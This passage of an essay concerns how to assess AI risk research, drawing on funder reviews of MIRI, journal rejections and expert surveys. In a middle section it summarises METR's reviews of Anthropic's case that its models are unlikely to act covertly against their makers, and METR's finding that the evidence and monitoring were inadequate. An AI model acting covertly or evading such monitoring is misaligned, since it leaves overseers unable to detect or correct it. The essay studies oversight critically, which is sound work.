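Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative". The reviewers had found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The theorem-proving paper was a notable exception, and the draft got very mixed reviews.

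The advisers compared the reviewed work, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They stressed "unsupervised" because they expected a supervised student to be substantially more productive. The comparison covers only the reviewed work, and MIRI did other things in those 18 months. Even so, the four written works had seven authors between them, and MIRI had put these works forward as some of its best.

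On relevance, the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Soares did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic either. He used logic because mathematics already had good tools for it, and hoped to learn something general about reasoners that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Reviewing theorems could not settle either of the questions on which Soares thought they really disagreed: how hard it would be to make a powerful system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

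Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal. If the review had gone better, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Some of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values when few others were writing about it, and its staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also took its own uncertainty into account, noting that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. That could mean MIRI's work looks better to people who understand it, or that people who find such work appealing spend longer on it.

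### Predicting a bad review

Before the review, MIRI predicted that readers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. At Beckstead's request, Soares made numerical predictions for the outside reviewers. The table compares these predictions with what happened.

| Work | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
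| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed the one outside reviewer |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unimpressed reviewers |
| Delayed feedback | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unimpressed reviewers, one of whom found errors |
| Draft on "optimal predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

The probabilities in the "good" column add up to 63%, so with one reviewer per work, MIRI's own director expected fewer than one in four verdicts to be favourable.

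If the prediction was right, the test was weaker for it. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that MIRI has or has not made real progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time in either case, a bad review doesn't change the odds. Now suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 60% of the time if the progress was real and 90% if it was not. A bad review then lowers the probability of progress from 50% to 40%, while a good one raises it to 80%. Under those assumptions, the donor should give little weight to the complaints about the weaker papers but take the praise for the theorem-proving paper seriously.

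Researchers whose work is weak could make the same prediction and be right. Anyone who says in advance that a test will not detect their progress should propose one that will. Beckstead had invited Soares to do so. The published excerpts of Soares's answer contain no such test, though Soares later wrote that MIRI should become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to.

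Soares's prediction also did not cover every part of the review. He gave a 45% chance that the advisers would consider "Inductive Coherence" good progress by MIRI's own standards, so that part was a fair test by his own estimate. The one adviser whose review of the paper is public did not think it addressed the problem to any great extent. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer reported several.

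Soares attached to his comments a deeper objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a result's difficulty is the wrong measure of its value. He argued that a technique that ends up in a safe AI will probably have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem will think it obvious. A hard proof may only mean that the researchers are still confused. On this view, asking how long a graduate student would need penalises the most useful results. This is a reasonable criticism of the questions put to the outsiders, but it is less convincing against the advisers, whom Open Philanthropy asked directly about usefulness, or against Dewey, who had far more time than an ordinary reviewer to see why a simple idea might matter.

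MIRI also had a fair complaint about the choice of papers. Soares saw "Inductive Coherence" and the delayed-feedback paper as two halves of one result. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the delayed-feedback paper gave a way to learn from patterns in past answers. For Soares, the interesting discovery was that the obvious methods for these two tasks were incompatible, which reviewers who each read only one paper could not see. He expected outsiders to think better of another paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" verdict. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria. Gregory Lewis, MIRI's critic in the earlier dispute about its output, thought MIRI should have sent the papers most likely to impress academics. Soares attributed the mismatch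 to miscommunication and said that MIRI had produced only ten papers on its technical agendas in the relevant period.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the part of the agenda that the review had covered. He gave this work roughly a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and little other safety research took place. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to about 10%. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

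Dewey also asked whether outsiders had simply misunderstood MIRI. He doubted it, because the reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and several had praised the theorem-proving paper. He thought people put off by an unfamiliar style would have been more dismissive of all the papers. MIRI's work on decision theory was a counterexample. He considered it a significant advance in philosophy, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. The same could in principle be true of computer scientists, but Dewey thought this less likely, partly because he knew of philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and rated it highly, and he had no equivalent evidence for the other work.

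Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought early mistakes about how an AI should reason could be just as hard to undo, and that basic theory was the way to avoid them.

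A 10% chance of being very useful is not a reason to stop funding research that hardly anyone else will fund. Dewey wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out if he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the earlier grant and close to the sum Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, the one item that no outsider had reviewed the year before. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated highly by one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with those qualifications who was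 as excited about MIRI's research. On balance, its technical advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. Another reason for the larger grant was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

Dunja Šešelja, the philosopher of science who criticised this grant, objected to the procedure as well as to MIRI's thin output. A single reviewer may have a bias or a blind spot that a second would correct. She wanted an open call for proposals with published criteria, a panel of specialists to compare the applicants, and money paid in stages as the winners met their targets. When she asked Open Philanthropy for its reasons, it said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

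Defenders of the grant replied that no ready-made panel existed. Experts in machine learning could judge whether a method would soon be practical, but they had no special insight into the risks of machines far more capable than today's. They argued that nobody could yet state the field's problems precisely enough for a call for proposals, and that a large public call would tempt groups to relabel their existing work. One commenter added that panels are good at making decisions that are easy to defend, which is a handicap for a funder looking for ideas most experts have missed.

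Šešelja answered that specialists can judge whether an idea is worth pursuing long before they can judge whether it is true. She gave the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. He was far too confident given his evidence, and the theory had serious problems, but geologists could have recognised that there were clear ways to investigate it.

She was right that a panel was possible, since Open Philanthropy had assembled something very like one in 2016. It had also published anonymous reviews then, so it could protect reviewers without keeping their reviews secret. But in making the grant, Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast among many sceptics is relevant evidence for that claim, and averaging a panel's opinions would hide it.

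The strength of the evidence depends on how many people the funder had asked. If each of ten qualified reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre paper, the chance that at least one will love it is about 65%. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody so enthusiastic, which suggests that it had consulted several people, but it did not say how many. Anyone who relies on a favourable review should report how many people they approached, including those who declined.

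In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years, this time on the recommendation of a committee. "Logical Induction" has remained theoretical. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning and owe nothing to the paper. The advisers had expected MIRI's work to be least useful if AI developed this way. From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private, in 2020 it reported that its newer projects had made too little progress, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It still considered the technical problems important, but thought researchers were very unlikely to solve them in time. The sceptical reviewers have so far been right about the work's practical use, although a funder who backs projects with a small chance of a large success should expect most of them to fail.

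### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Commissioned review has since spread to the safety claims of AI companies. Anthropic, which Amodei now heads, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report sets out its case on misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions) as eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Explicit claims are easier to review than an agenda because a reader can accept some and reject others.

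METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

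A single grade would have hidden the reviewers' most useful finding, that the evidence was inadequate. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reason will stop holding as they improve, and the company will then have to rely on the evidence that the reviewers found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review of Anthropic's report as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, when companies hold a veto, readers cannot know how many unfavourable reviews were never published.

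METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research, and was done on better terms. The reviewers saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could say whether it had and whether this affected the findings. The verdict was again divided, as METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For an earlier review of the same topic, METR (2026) published both its original assessment and an updated one that accounted for planned changes to Anthropic's report, so readers can see how discussions with the company affected the assessment.

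### Choices for a commissioner

Anyone who commissions reviews has to decide who picks the work. Authors know which of their papers matter but will hide the weak ones, and a commissioner who sets extra conditions on which papers qualify may exclude the best ones. One compromise is to let the authors nominate half the papers and draw the rest at random from everything they produced in the period under review. The commissioner should also ask the authors which papers belong together and give reviewers each group in full.

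Reviewers' time is harder to find than the money to pay them. Seventeen reviews at $600 each, in line with the Alignment Journal's draft rates, would cost $10,200, or about 0.3% of MIRI's 2017 grant. A specialist with a few hours to spare can check a proof but will rarely learn enough to judge a research programme. Someone who spends 100 hours talking to the authors can judge the programme, but may absorb their assumptions. It makes sense to use both kinds of reader and to keep their assessments separate.

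Reviewers can be candid more easily when they are anonymous, especially in a small field where they may later need a job or a grant from the people involved. But anonymity also prevents readers from checking for conflicts of interest. Publishing the reviewers' reasons without their names makes up for much of this, and some reviewers will agree to sign, as several did for Open Philanthropy's later reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The people under review should have a chance to correct errors and publish a reply, but not a veto.

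The commissioner should also write down, before any reviews arrive, which results would lead to which decision. After all the work in 2016, Open Philanthropy still thought it could make a case for any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

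## Publishing in journals or elsewhere

Few assessors can afford to commission reviews, so most rely on the ones that journals have already obtained. But much AI risk research has never appeared in a journal. That counts against a paper only if a journal rejected it as weak. The author may not have submitted it, a journal may have rejected it as outside its scope, or the editors may still be deciding.

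### What a missing article can mean

How much an assessor can infer from a paper's absence from journals depends mostly on how many authors submit to them. Suppose that half the papers on a topic are good, and that a good paper has an 80% chance of eventually getting into a journal if its author submits it, while a weak one has a 30% chance. If every author submits, a paper that never appears in a journal has only a 22% chance of being good. If one author in ten submits, the chance is 49%, so the paper's absence is almost no evidence of its quality.

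The assessor should ask the authors where they sent the paper, when, and what the editors replied. Referees' reports are the best evidence of weakness, especially if two referees found the same error independently and later versions of the paper still contain it. A quick rejection without reports suggests the paper was outside the journal's scope. But editors also cite scope to politely reject papers they think are poor, so it helps to check whether the journal has published the same kind of argument about another subject.

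An assessor can recognise a delay by comparing the preprint's age with the journal's usual time to publication. In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong looked up several journals and found that publication took nearly two years on average. At that pace, the lack of a journal version of a preprint from 2025 means little.

### The argument over journals in 2011 and 2012

In 2011 the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had no articles in established journals. Luke Muehlhauser, who had just left an IT job to write about AI and would soon become the institute's director, urged it to publish there. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and thought it had not caught up with Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas of ten years earlier, partly because the institute had never explained them in academic language. He argued that journal articles would impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult and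 save its staff from repeatedly answering the same elementary questions. They would also attract criticism, some of it correct and useful.

Most of Muehlhauser's post was advice on getting past referees, although he admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal. His main example was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky imagined someone who chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond that is really in box B, and said that this person's "volition" was for box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. They would say that the person wants the diamond as an end, and box A only as a mistaken means to it. Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" both for correcting such mistakes and for changing what a person ultimately wants, which philosophers treat separately.

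"Extrapolation" here covers both correcting someone's beliefs about boxes and changing what they ultimately want. Only the second changes their values, so an argument that justifies the first may not justify the second. This is a problem of substance, whereas a referee's objection to the new word would have been about style. Authors who blame a rejection on unfamiliar vocabulary should check whether the vocabulary obscured a similar problem.

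Muehlhauser soon posted a list of reasons for the institute not to publish in journals. He wrote that articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, that it was easier to collaborate with established academics, as Carl Shulman was doing, and that Nick Bostrom's preprints had reached readers directly. One commenter replied that peer review turns a pretty good paper into a really good one, and stops authors from misdescribing earlier work to readers who do not know it. Another mentioned Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without sending it to a journal. But other mathematicians spent years checking that proof and writing it out in full, and few unpublished papers get that much attention.

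In 2012 Alyssa Vance argued that academic papers were a bad way to discuss the institute's ideas, but did not dispute their use for winning prestige or satisfying funders. Vance made eleven objections, including that papers take months or years to appear, cost $30 or more each behind paywalls, have few readers and must satisfy conformist referees. By contrast, when the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, Yudkowsky answered at similar length in about three weeks. Vance also could not remember ever being convinced of an informal philosophical argument by a paper.

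Muehlhauser, by now the institute's director, replied that he no longer agreed with either of his earlier posts. He said that almost all of the institute's discussion already took place in conversations, emails and forums, and that progress on the theory did not depend on papers. The institute wrote papers to reach busy people who used peer review as a filter, and because the format forced authors to be clear and to cite their sources. It put them on its own website at once, which avoided the delay and paywalls of journals. As evidence that papers worked, he named Jason Matheny, who later headed the RAND Corporation, and Nick Beckstead, who later led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. He thought both had become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste".

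Vance was right about discussion and Muehlhauser was right about recruitment, and the two views are compatible. Two readers are not much evidence, though, and both could have read "Astronomical Waste" on Bostrom's website without caring that a journal had published it. The most useful detail for an assessor is that Muehlhauser said the institute would not publish in a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions that did not improve the paper. Academics can rarely make that choice, because their careers depend on publication. The lack of a journal article is therefore weaker evidence against an institute like MIRI than against a university department.

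A good argument posted on a forum instead of in a journal may have thousands of readers and still never reach the people who compile evidence for governments and companies. One researcher who did this work for several years recalled searching academic databases, mostly leaving out unpublished work, and never including a forum post.

### Rejections on both sides

Jakub Growiec, an economist who has mostly worked on growth theory, wrote "The Economics of p(doom)" with Klaus Prettner. The paper is about economic growth and human extinction under advanced AI ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). Conference audiences received it well, but in November 2025 Growiec reported that journals had desk-rejected it seven times. One of them, *Futures*, replied that the topic "falls outside of the scope of this journal", although it describes itself as a journal for the interdisciplinary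 study of futures.

Another journal sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it. One referee, whose report was apparently four sentences long, found too little factual support. The other complained that the probabilities were subjective, that the definitions gave no practical way to build a safe AI, and that the paper was too absolute in assuming that an AI takeover could never be reversed.

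Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often losing control of an AI leads to human extinction, because there are no past cases to count, and that his conclusion did not depend on any particular probability. In most of the cases he and Prettner considered, even a very small chance of extinction justified spending more to reduce it. This answers the complaint about probabilities well, but the case for spending also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which is just as hard to measure. He was also right that a paper on the economics of an unsolved problem need not solve it. But he answered the question about irreversibility with a joke about film heroes who win in the end, and it deserved a better answer. People might recover from some kinds of lost control but not from extinction, which affects how much it is worth spending to avoid each.

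He blamed the rejections on economists' preference for data, which in AI are out of date by the time anyone publishes them, and on editors' fear of the subject. The first explanation is plausible. His only support for the second was that people in general tend to deny death. He acknowledged some exceptions, including an invited volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research and an article in a leading journal by Chad Jones, a well-known Stanford economist. The invitation and Jones's reputation gave these works an advantage that ordinary submissions lack. One commenter, however, had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on the subject after many rejections, and said that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. If that is typical, the difficulty may have more to do with speculative catastrophes in general than with AI.

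The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for prioritising existential risk is much weaker than its defenders think. He says that when leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism, it is most often because referees or editors consider the positions he criticises too poor to need an answer. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on theorems meant to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, calling some of the arguments it criticised "silly napkin-math". The editor feared that "publishing a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy" to their authors' claim to be doing science.

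Another referee made Thorstad strengthen a conclusion. In his draft, he wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". The referee thought only the assumptions that made this value extremely small were worth discussing. In the published version, Thorstad says that under many assumptions, work with short-term benefits is worth more than work aimed at the distant future. Because referees may have changed a journal article's tone, checking the preprint, where there is one, can help readers identify the author's considered view.

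Thorstad also leaves his own probabilities out of his academic papers, because he expects referees to say that his arguments do not support them and to make him remove them. Growiec's referee made the same complaint about a paper on the other side of the debate, so at least part of Growiec's difficulty probably came from a general dislike of unsupported numbers.

Both explanations reflect well on the people who give them. Growiec says that editors were afraid of his topic, and Thorstad says that his opponents' arguments were too weak to discuss. Thorstad's explanation is better supported, because he quotes an editor who says so. If that attitude is common, leading journals will contain few defences or refutations of AI risk arguments. An assessor should not infer from a lack of refutations that philosophers have no answer to the arguments, or from a lack of defences that referees read them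 closely and found them unconvincing.

### What a study of rejections would need

Anecdotes like these show that a kind of rejection happens, and sometimes why, but not how often. How unusual Growiec's seven desk rejections are depends on how selective the journals were, which he does not say. If each journal rejects half of its submissions without review, and the decisions are independent, a paper has less than a 1% chance of seven desk rejections in a row. If each rejects 80%, the chance is 21%, and at 90% it is 48%. People with remarkable stories are also more likely to tell them, and some of those stories arise by chance. Among 1,000 papers sent to seven journals that each desk-reject half of their submissions, about eight would be rejected by all seven through luck alone.

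A proper study would start from the journals' complete submission records, including papers that authors later abandoned. People who did not know the outcomes would sort the submissions by topic. The researchers would then match each paper on AI risk with a paper on another subject that used a similar method and had an author of similar standing, and compare what happened to the two at each stage. Matching on method matters a great deal. If economics editors reject most papers without data, comparing Growiec's paper with an ordinary empirical one would make that habit look like hostility to AI risk.

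The study would also have to be fairly large. If journals desk-reject 50% of the matched papers and 65% of those on AI risk, the researchers would need about 170 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few journals receive that many papers on AI risk, so several journals would have to pool their records.

Even a clear difference would not prove bias, since papers on AI risk might be worse on average. To test for bias, the researchers could ask editors to judge short descriptions of papers that are identical except for the catastrophe they discuss. They could also follow the rejected papers for some years to see whether other journals accepted them and whether specialists found serious mistakes.

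### Newer places to publish

Review on forums such as the AI Alignment Forum is still the quickest, but it doesn't produce a decision that outsiders can cite. Several newer venues issue such decisions.

Researchers can also publish at conferences. ICML, one of the largest in machine learning, has had a separate track for position papers since 2024, and the AAAI conference added a track on alignment in 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and has its own proceedings. That conference covers ethics as well as safety, so a safety paper there may get a reviewer from outside the safety community. An assessor should check whether a conference paper is in the formal proceedings or its authors only presented it.

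Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) describes, from experience, a weakness of conference review. The journal used to review its papers together, once a year, for an associated conference. Because the organisers had to find all the reviewers at once, they often chose reviewers for their availability rather than their expertise. Some papers also got a hasty decision because a review was missing or needed more discussion. In October 2026 the journal began taking submissions all year, so that editors can look for a suitable reviewer for each paper.

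The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions in the same month. It requires authors to post a preprint, and it judges papers on whether they are correct, add to a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and are the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* also asks for negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the reason for the failure is clear. Most journals rarely publish negative results, but assessors need them to find out which ideas people have already tried.

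The organisers had tested some of their methods on the proceedings of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. *An Alignment Journal features and policies* reports that they offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary, which came to about $850 a paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies. There was little conflict over the summaries. However, the journal's plan lets authors withdraw a paper if they cannot accept its summary, in which case the journal publishes neither. If many authors do this, the published summaries will be more favourable than the reviewers' assessments were overall.

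The Alignment Journal's website also lists papers while they are under review. In late 2026 it listed four, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. Anyone who saves the list over time will be able to see which papers the journal sent to review but never published, although papers that editors reject without review may never appear on it.

A specialist journal can become a last resort. In a discussion of an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one researcher recalled people's advice to try a "real conference" first and then send the paper to a venue for artificial general intelligence, so that it was at least published somewhere. A small field also has few referees who are not friends or rivals of the author. The journal's senior editors include Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI associate. They also include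 Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford engineer, who built their reputations outside the field. Acceptance will mean more to outsiders if editors like these two handle some of the contested papers.

Growiec's paper would probably be out of scope even for this journal, which does not expect to review much work on the social effects of AI for now. Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, explained that the journal can only review a subject well if it has a good editor for it. A new technical journal also takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards, since seeming even slightly unrigorous could hurt it. The policy is sensible for the journal, but it does not give economists and many philosophers a new place to publish.

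The Unjournal may suit papers on existential risk from AI better than a journal. It commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research in economics, forecasting and other quantitative social science, including work on AI governance and catastrophic risks. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* gives papers a priority score from 0 to 100. The score measures how useful an evaluation would be, so an assessor should not quote it as a grade for the paper.

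### A proposed code for checking safety research

Choosing better venues will not help much if reviewers check the wrong things. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the usual standards of machine learning suit claims about what a system can do, while safety researchers often need to show what it will not do, even when someone tries to make it misbehave. A system with a high average score can still be unsafe if its rare failures are disastrous. The paper, published in July, therefore proposes eight principles, each scored 0 if absent, 1 if partly met and 2 if met. Navaie applied them to eight well-known papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The averages below give each paper equal weight.

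| Principle | What earns a 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and test procedures for scrutiny, or a reasoned list of what the authors are withholding | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, all funding and conflicts of interest, and a public way to correct errors | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Clear measures and baselines, and at least one test of robustness | 1 |
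| Independent verification | A check by outsiders, or a package designed to let them make one | 0.63 |
| Care of materials | Versioned code and data with a permanent identifier and a named maintainer | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | A systematic attempt to make the system fail | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | A structured list of assumptions and unknowns, and of what would prove the claim wrong | 0 |
| Decision relevance | What the claim does and does not imply, and when to rely on it | 1 |

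Full reporting would help most with the problem of missing articles, because it would bring failed experiments into the record. It also requires authors to disclose any access to models or data that someone repeating the work would not have. Under the transparency rule, authors can publish everything, remove dangerous details, share material only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release. If they withhold anything, a committee that includes an outsider must record what was withheld and why, and set a date or condition for reconsidering.

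Independent verification is the principle closest to ordinary checking, and Navaie is inconsistent about it. Navaie says the eight papers scored near zero on it, but their average is 0.63, level with transparency and behind only two other principles. A score of 1 means good checks by the authors' own team and none by outsiders, so the papers may well have lacked independent checks, but "near zero" misreports the scores. The summary of the rules gives a 2 for a package that outsiders have used, while the full version accepts one that nobody has tried, as long as it comes with a clear protocol and support for people who want to try it. The definition of the eighth principle also changes, from separating fact from speculation to guiding decisions. The paper had been through peer review, and Navaie thanks the reviewers for improving its clarity.

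The scores also depend on judgement. A second person scored three of the eight papers and agreed with the first on 20 of the 24 scores (83%). This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The GPT-4 report got 0 for independent verification, although it describes tests by outside experts, including the group that later became METR. A scorer could justify the 0 by saying that those tests did not address the report's central claim, but the score then depends on what the scorer takes that claim to be.

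In a separate pilot, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. Navaie calculates that the true share could be as high as 28%, and concludes that independent checking cannot be common. But a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it was published. A fairer test would take papers two or three years old and search for later attempts to replicate them. Nine of the ten papers did acknowledge their limitations.

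Some of the proposals do not depend on these figures. One is to choose important safety claims by lottery for independent checking, so that authors cannot steer checkers away from their weakest work. If the lottery picks one claim in ten, a laboratory with one unsound claim has a 10% chance of having it checked, while a laboratory with ten has about a 65% chance of having at least one checked. Navaie also suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Somebody would still have to publish the results, and in the discussion under *An Alignment Journal coming soon*, the organisers said that they did not yet plan to support replications of experiments.

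The code suits experiments better than arguments. It requires little of exploratory work, mainly that authors label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but all eight principles apply to claims used to justify governance decisions. *Superintelligence* was exploratory when Bostrom wrote it, but governments now act on ideas from it. Nobody can replicate a philosophical argument, and a red team for one would have to consist of philosophers who try to refute it. Journals could help by publishing more critical papers like the one Thorstad's editor rejected.

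## Asking researchers how likely a catastrophe is

Learning how likely researchers in general think a catastrophe is requires a survey, because a referee's report gives only one specialist's opinion of one paper. Survey results depend a great deal on which researchers are asked and how the questions are worded.

### Kruel's email interviews

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed a short list of questions about AI to people he considered experts and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the posts and reprints the email. Most of the 36 participants worked on AI, including the longtime researchers Nils Nilsson and Alan Bundy, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Kruel also asked a few outsiders, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian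 Richard Carrier.

Kruel changed his questions over time. In 2011 he asked Legg how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, with no time limit. Legg replied that this depended on the definitions, since extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year period he offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Kruel's last version set a limit of 100 years and replaced "badly done AI" with AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe.

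Both versions ask for a conditional probability, which is easy to misquote as the overall risk. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that anyone will build such an AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if someone does, puts the overall risk from it at 10%. If only the 50% were quoted, this researcher would seem five times as worried as a colleague who also puts the overall risk at 10%.

An average of the replies would be unreliable because Kruel picked the people himself and did not publish how many ignored him. His subject line included "possible risks from artificial intelligence", so anyone who thought the topic silly could delete the email. The email also named earlier participants, which may have influenced who took part. The interviews are still worth reading for the experts' reasons, which most later surveys left out.

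### From opinions to a number

A survey that supports a statement about "AI researchers" takes more work. The organisers first define the population, for example everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. They invite all of them or a random sample, describe the outcome precisely, and count how many reply. They then have to summarise answers that may range from 0% to 100%.

Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. On average, respondents gave a chance of about one in three that machines as capable as humans would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But people from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave "extremely bad" a 24% chance, while those from a list of the 100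 most cited AI authors gave it 8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that answered a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are mostly already worried about it, and the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers.

The choice of summary also affects which figure a journalist could accurately put in a headline. Suppose nine researchers give extinction these chances: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. The mean is about 16%, mainly because one person said 90%. Four of the nine (44%) gave at least 10%.

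The mean, the median and the share above a threshold also change by different amounts when one person's answer changes. If the most worried person had said 50% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to about 11% and the other two figures would stay the same. If the person in the middle had said 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise by only about half a point. The median best describes a typical opinion, and the share above a threshold best shows how many people take the danger seriously. The mean makes sense as a combined estimate only for someone who trusts all nine people equally, including the most worried one.

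### Etzioni's question about timing

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a poll of distinguished researchers who had been named fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He gave 193 fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

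Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Russell was one of the fellows Etzioni had polled, and he had chosen "more than 25 years" while publicly warning about the risk. Bostrom, too, thought experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates.

Etzioni's better criticism of Müller and Bostrom's poll was that it relied too much on small specialist conferences. His own sample was more distinguished, and a 41% response rate is good for this kind of survey. His results are informative about danger only for the 25% who chose "never", since they cannot also expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. The other 75% could have held any view of the danger. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 60 years, for example, may still think it will probably kill everyone. Asking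 about timing is reasonable, because it affects how soon someone needs to work on the problem, as long as nobody reports the answer as a judgement of the risk.

In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041, which Etzioni described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. When AI researchers answered the latest large survey, 2041 was 18 years away. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, though that is a lower bar than superintelligence.

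### The AI Impacts surveys

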